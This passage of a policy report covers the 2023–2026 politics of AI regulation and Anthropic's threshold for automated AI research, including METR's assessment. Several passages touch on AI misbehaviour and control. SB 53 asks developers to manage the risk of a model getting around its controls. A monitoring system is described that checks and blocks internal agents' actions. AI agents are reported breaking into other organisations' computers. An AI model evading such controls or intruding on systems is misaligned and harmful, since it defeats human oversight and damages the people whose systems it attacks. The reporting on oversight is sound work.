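Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested billions of dollars in AI companies. In June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, Andreessen (2023) published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay arguing that people own and control AI like any other technology. He wrote that AI has no goals and will not come alive any more than a toaster will (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

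In October 2023, Marc Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) quotes his hope for "an intelligence takeoff that will expand our capabilities to unimagined heights". Andreessen also calls for "accelerationism" to fulfil the Law of Accelerating Returns, Kurzweil's name for the exponential trends he bases his forecast on. Andreessen's "techno-capital upward spiral" is broader than Good's feedback loop because markets and technology of every kind drive it.

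Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder, as 404 Media reports. On this argument, the faster someone expects AI to improve, the more deaths they should expect from a year's delay. Vinge had expected both rapid progress and a loss of human control. Andreessen expected only the rapid progress, so his belief in a takeoff gave him another reason to oppose safety rules. It didn't make him more supportive of rules for present harms, since his manifesto lists tech ethics and risk management as enemies.

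Meyer calls the manifesto effective-accelerationist, after an online movement known as "e/acc", whose members call their opponents "doomers" and "decels". Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote as "Beff Jezos". The movement's early *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* start from thermodynamics and the way living matter organises itself to extract energy from its surroundings. The movement's wealthy supporters included the investor Joe Lonsdale, who had Verdon on his podcast and praised e/acc as an antidote to distrust of technology. Lonsdale later gave money to the main political fund against strict AI laws.

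Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is harder to classify. At a 2024 event, an interviewer asked him whether it was possible to meet both AI's demand for energy and climate goals. Schmidt answered that the world would miss those goals anyway, and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", according to ITPro. He was hoping that future AI would solve a problem that current AI adds to. In the same talk he described AI as "the arrival of an alien intelligence", according to TechSpot. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in companies building AI.

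Schmidt was talking about energy, though his remark is often taken as a view on AI regulation in general. In December 2024 he warned that people might need to unplug an AI that could improve itself (Confino, 2024), so he was evidently willing to constrain AI because of self-improvement, though not because of its electricity use.

### California's SB 1047

The first big legislative fight was over SB 1047, a bill that the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, as well as some expensive modifications of such models. It aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, as Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, explains. Developers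 would have had to:

- write a safety plan and submit it to the state attorney general
- be able to shut down completely any model they controlled
- accept liability if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety

The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development.

Several of these duties applied before a developer began training, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The bill would therefore have covered a model that a company used only to build its successor and never released. But it did not single out automated research, and its supporters warned about catastrophe more generally. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement. Nathan Calvin, who worked there, said that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly", in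 a statement that Wiener's office published after the bill failed. Someone could share that sense of urgency without expecting AI to redesign itself.

AI companies and investors split over the bill, but not according to whether they expected rapid progress:

- **Andreessen Horowitz** opposed it. The firm argued that the bill would burden startups and discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify.
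- **OpenAI** opposed it too. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should handle the risks of frontier models because they affect national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.
- **Anthropic** first asked for changes, including that the state punish developers for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing safety practices beforehand. After legislators amended the bill, Dario Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.
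- **Elon Musk** said that California should probably pass it, and compared it to the regulation of any other product that might endanger the public.

None of the stated objections depended on an intelligence explosion being impossible. OpenAI's objection is especially hard to attribute to disbelief, because Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency 15 months earlier and the company still expected to build superintelligence. Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his own company, xAI. It would also have covered OpenAI, which he was suing at the time, but his support was consistent with what he had said about AI for a decade.

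Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, giving three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. It also didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Finally, in his view, it was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

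Someone who expects an explosion could agree with Newsom's first reason, since fast software progress would soon make the bill's computing threshold out of date. They would disagree with his last reason, because the evidence might arrive too late to act on. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. He also noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor might worry about losing them whatever he thought about superintelligence, but the letter doesn't show how much that worry affected his decision.

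In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, the session's main bill on frontier oversight, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called specific, known risks. The passage of these laws on present harms suggests that debate about catastrophe had not used up the legislature's attention. Newsom credited SB 1047 with having "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

### The laws that followed

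Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It drops the shutdown requirement, the new board and liability for catastrophes, and relies mainly on transparency. Developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

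SB 53 covers models that companies use only internally. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. But the law defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, not by how much of a company's research is done by AI. A company could therefore automate most of its research without reporting it, if it judged that doing so created no such risk.

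New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace most of it with rules modelled on SB 53, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators also took up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

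Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed HB 286, a bill that addressed both frontier models and present harms. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, and those with popular chatbots that might attract children to have a child protection plan as well. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate, and Fiefia plans to bring it back.

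### Sacks and the federal attempts to override the states

The White House's letter was part of a longer effort to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who moved to strike it, had objected that it would leave children and creative artists without protection. Concern about present harms therefore preserved the states' power to pass frontier laws such as SB 53, whose sponsors were mainly worried about catastrophic risks.

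Five weeks later, David Sacks, the technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that events had refuted the "Doomer narratives". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his post, which the economist Tyler Cowen endorsed there. Sacks's argument runs as follows:

1. The "doomers" predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence.
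2. Instead, the leading models perform about equally well, and companies keep overtaking each other, which "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff.
3. Models are also specialising, and still need people to set their goals, supply context and check their work.
4. Power will therefore probably remain spread among many companies and people, which is good for innovation and for America in its race with China.

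Sacks added that this could change. His evidence counts against the idea that a takeoff had already begun, and against forecasts that one company would already be far ahead. It is weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most AI research, because no company had reached that point in August 2025. Several companies could also speed up together, so the closeness of the leading models doesn't rule out an explosion. Sacks also called apocalyptic predictions of job losses as overhyped as AGI.

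Sacks's argument is also hard to reconcile with the urgency of the race he wanted America to win. If nobody can pull far ahead, there is much less reason to race. Ordinary economic competition would still matter, but it doesn't require ignoring the risks. Sacks nevertheless told an audience in January 2026 that pessimism about AI could make the United States lose the race (Fortune, 2026).

Sacks's post appeared after the moratorium had failed, so it can't explain that attempt, but it may have helped to justify later ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these later attempts. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked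 Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of state laws like Colorado's.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It did not concern superintelligence. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and before any court ruled, the state replaced it with one based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Less than two years before xAI fought the Colorado law, Musk had backed a 2024 bill meant to prevent catastrophes. Under the distraction claim, we would expect this pattern from someone preoccupied with superintelligence,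 but xAI also had a plain business reason to sue.

Congress has moved towards a compromise. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, and a safety group criticised their draft for doing too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators objected to the suspension. The pair's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from adding their own requirements for AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia still objected to a three-year suspension in December. He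 said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI," using the speed of AI as an argument for letting states legislate.

The industry's case against state regulation is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on the group's assumptions. The estimate is based on businesses using AI sooner rather than on AI improving itself.

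### The political funds

Both sides also set up super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit on American elections. The amounts below come from Stan, Sledge, Scripps News and the Los Angeles Times, and include donations and pledges as of different dates.

| Fund | Aim | Reported money | Largest known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, with one national set of rules overriding state laws | $125 million | Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25 million |
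| Public First | Stronger safeguards | $80 million | Anthropic, about half; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Meta's two funds | AI policy in state elections | $65 million | Meta |

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the totals for the two main networks. Some donors to Public First are anonymous. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred an associated nonprofit from spending the company's donation on elections. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the funds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

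The funds' advertisements reveal little about what donors believe. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) that Leading the Future planned to talk about the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. The group's spokesman did say that one of its aims was winning the race against China.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections in 2026, 42% of it for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

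By the autumn, voters had turned against data centres and feared for their jobs, and the networks stayed away from most close races. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The funds had fought largely over rules for frontier AI, but voters complained mainly about harms they could already see.

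### Belief, disbelief or money

Belief in an intelligence explosion doesn't separate the two sides. Brockman helped found OpenAI to build AGI, and Amodei expects much the same technology. Yet Brockman is among the largest donors to the fund opposing strict AI laws, while Amodei's company is the largest known donor to the fund supporting them. They may disagree about how dangerous the technology is, or about whether state laws would make it safer.

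Some opponents of AI laws are motivated by disbelief in an intelligence explosion, as Sacks openly said. But disbelief doesn't by itself lead people to oppose AI laws. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of an explosion and still want transparency and audits. Disbelief also can't explain how broad the opposition was. Someone who objected only because they thought an explosion would never happen would fight bills like SB 1047 and leave Colorado's discrimination law alone, but the moratorium, the executive order and the lawsuits targeted both kinds of law.

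Commercial interest fits that breadth better. AI companies and their investors pay for compliance whether a law concerns superintelligence or biased hiring. Most of the stated arguments, about startups, innovation and conflicting state rules, would make sense in any industry. For Andreessen, a general dislike of regulation would fit as well, and nobody can separate its influence from that of his investments.

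Commercial interest alone does not easily explain Anthropic's position, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose costs on it too. It may gain a reputation for safety, or hope that the rules will hold back less careful rivals. But it has given about $40 million to a campaign for rules that bind it, and belief in the danger explains that more simply than it explains anything its opponents did.

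## Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and METR's outside check

Anthropic turned its expectation of automated AI research into a rule for itself long before it paid for a campaign for AI laws. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, describes capabilities that would make its models more dangerous and the precautions it should take before reaching them. One of those capabilities is dramatically speeding up AI research. Outsiders can check conduct against a rule like this more easily than against an essay. They had a chance to do so in November 2026, when an independent group reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic announced days later that it had met the threshold for this capability.

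### The thresholds and the dropped pledge

In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. Anthropic wrote little about automated research in that version, except to briefly describe a future model whose theft would greatly help a malicious AI project. In October 2024, it set two thresholds for automated research. Anthropic would reach one when a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the other when AI caused a "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years of AI progress in one year.

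Anthropic measured that progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress in one year would be a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35). Both observed and projected progress would count. Anthropic would have to guard its models more closely against theft if it passed either threshold.

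Version 3 of the policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it promised safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead. This is a form of the racing argument, which holds that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to find the argument convincing. It warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained rivals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

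Anthropic kept the threshold of two years' progress in one year. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models hard to steal even for the world's best-resourced hackers, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement). In August 2026 Anthropic replaced simple definitions of its thresholds with more specific ones, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Specific definitions are easier to check, but a company that can rewrite a threshold as it approaches has some control over when it crosses it.

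Other developers have set different thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold at a model that helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. The "Critical" threshold is an AI that surpasses human research scientists, or one that can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has one threshold for AI that substantially speeds up progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, and another for AI that can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost.

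A developer whose AI had doubled its pace would therefore have reached Anthropic's threshold and one of Google's, but would still be far from the speed at which OpenAI promised to halt. In July 2025, the European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when looking for severe risks, but lets them define their own levels of acceptable risk.

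### Anthropic's own figures

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of contributions in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

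In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work.

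Anthropic was more cautious about how fast the models are improving, which none of these figures measures. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In September it had still found no sustained doubling in speed due to AI, although its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

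Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" in August, but less confidently than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests of research tasks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that publicly available models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. As tests of individual tasks stop being informative, a threshold has to depend more on the overall pace of progress, which outsiders can't see without a company's help.

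### METR's assessment

Anthropic gave that help to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic over a February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and in May METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

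For the new assessment, METR examined internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reached these conclusions:

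- Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- Taking all the evidence together, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
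- Faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.
- AI probably accounts for most of it. METR's tentative estimate is about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.
- AI mainly assists human researchers, and can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.
- METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

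If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October then depends on whether the threshold covers all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR's estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.8 from 2.

A doubling is also far less than the productivity gain Anthropic's staff reported. Those who used the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR took this average from interviews and informal polls, so it may well be inflated. But by Amdahl's law, even a true twelvefold gain might only double the overall pace. Suppose people's work takes up 55% of the time needed to develop a better model, and waiting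 for experiments and training runs takes up the rest. If people work 12 times faster and the waiting doesn't change, development takes about half as long.

### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

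Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to speed up, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to take the second point seriously, because a method of accelerating AI research would be one of the most dangerous things to publish. It would also be one of the most valuable things to keep from a competitor, and outsiders can't tell which of these reasons led Anthropic to make any particular redaction.

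The public therefore mostly sees the test scores, which critics interpret differently. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but that can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's judgement.

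Including three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. With only public models, a reader could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

METR names other reasons why it might be overstating the acceleration. Its scores come from tasks with answers that are easy to check, so they may not reflect progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. For example, if its scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year since, its new pace would be 1.9 times its old one. But if a typical frontier developer was gaining 13 points a year in the earlier period, Anthropic's new pace would be only about 1.5 times the normal one, and part of the apparent acceleration would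 be Anthropic catching up. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against its competitors' models. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which an average over the year would understate.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly strong, but readers largely have to trust METR on the exact size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

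### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress that is twice as fast isn't necessarily an intelligence explosion, because the pace could double once and then stay there.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR's later report might have led him to a lower estimate, since it reports a larger effect of AI on research than many people had expected. The rough figures that Cunningham and colleagues give for their own model already implied that the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Estimates this far apart are of little help to a regulator deciding how much time is left.

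*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites, gives more direct evidence of what AI still lacks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and managed the engineering, but the two papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model ended much the same way.

This fits METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". An assistant that can't tell good ideas from bad ones is still very useful to someone who can, particularly when trying an idea takes almost no effort. The agents' failure is therefore evidence against the view that Anthropic could soon do research without its human researchers,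 but not against a doubling of pace. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models.

METR thinks there is a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, and can't rule out a much faster pace within six months. Its report changed the forecasts of some experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and now treats the report as strong evidence for superintelligence within one or two years. Because he was responding to a measurement he hadn't expected, his new belief is harder to dismiss as the product of a movement or a sales pitch, although much of the measurement is secret.

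### Crossing the threshold

On the same day, METR published a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

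Anthropic said in its August report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, and readers could not tell from the statement alone how close the figure was to 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, concluded from their report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

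McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He promised that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, an account of where it stood under its policy, and new safety and security measures.

Part of the answer came sooner, in the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. The company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told them it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models. In documentation dated the day before, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold, but that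 this assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast was more cautious than waiting for proof, because the model that provided the proof might already be being used to develop its successor. But Anthropic may also have had other reasons to make the declaration. Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about important facts, while a company's own safety policy carries no comparable penalty. Investors may well also regard fast progress as good news.

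### What Anthropic did about it

In the new filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications, according to 80,000 Hours. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it declared the threshold met, and continued with its listing, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes. Its policy no longer required it to pause, so it broke no promise. Under the 2023 pledge, Anthropic would at least have had to show that its safety measures had kept up before training more powerful models.

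Some of the precautions were in place before the threshold was. By August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitoring system checked every action before an agent carried it out. Over the month, it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 of the roughly one billion that Anthropic analysed. A second system picked out transcripts for closer review, and staff looked at about 50 urgent cases a week. Monitoring like this is the sort of precaution Anthropic had planned for the threshold, although a company with 30,000 agents working in its code would want some of it for ordinary reasons. The monitoring doesn't show whether Anthropic's security could now stop a well-funded government from stealing a model, and the company's own assurance would be poor evidence that it could.

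Anthropic has also measured how much of its computing power goes to safety. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used by AI itself. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. If it repeats the measurement, outsiders will be able to see whether safety's share rises now that the company has met the threshold. They could never track OpenAI's promise of 20% in this way.

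Anthropic's invitation to METR is the best evidence that belief in automated research led the company to support oversight. McCandlish says the company began arranging the assessment earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's findings somewhat embarrassed Anthropic because they appeared during Amodei's campaign for the industry to slow down, but the company allowed METR to publish them. The work was all frontier oversight and did not directly help people harmed by AI already in use, but there is no sign that it took staff or money away from efforts to help them.

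So expecting to reach the threshold seems to have changed more than reaching it did. Anthropic's business plan helps explain why. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as saying that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also concludes that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. On that reading, the event that Anthropic's safety policy treats as a warning is also a step toward its main commercial goal.

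Anthropic faces only weak outside pressure to treat it as a warning. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the developers decide what to promise in them. METR can report its findings only as far as Anthropic allows. Congress could go further, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

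## The calls to slow AI development in 2026

By the time Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, its chief executive had spent two months asking the industry to slow down. Others at frontier developers had asked before him. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 letters, many of those calling for a slowdown in 2026 gave AI that builds better AI as a main reason. AI agents had also started breaking into other organisations' computers, which gave them a reason that didn't depend on expecting an intelligence explosion.

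### From an option to a plan

Anthropic made the first call on 4 June, in *When AI builds itself*. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of policy scholars who doubt that self-improving software would become all-powerful, quotes a longer passage. In it, Anthropic added that without global coordination, companies and governments would face hard decisions about safety under competitive pressure. Anthropic did not offer to stop alone. Some headlines blurred the difference between wanting the option to pause and urging a pause. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported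 the post under a headline in which Anthropic "urges a global pause".

Six days later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding law. He had backed transparency rules in 2025 because he thought nobody yet knew enough to write stricter ones. He now thought that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with alarming skill at hacking, had provided enough evidence to do so. He wanted rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. He expected that still stricter measures might become necessary, but didn't want to call for them before the evidence supported them.

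The next call came on 28 July, when 1,134 people at leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the letter and reproduced it in his newsletter. The signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Google and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Two weeks later the letter had 1,376 signatures, at least a quarter of them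 anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026).

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed pacing with the White House, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company could easily support the letter because it called for the means to slow down but left open when anyone should use them. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI's own statement placed the need "at some point in the future".

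In early September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The British magazine Prospect finds it odd that a junior researcher caused such alarm by repeating old warnings, and suggests that he may have done so because people were already uneasy about AI.

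Days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, so that they can check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
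3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

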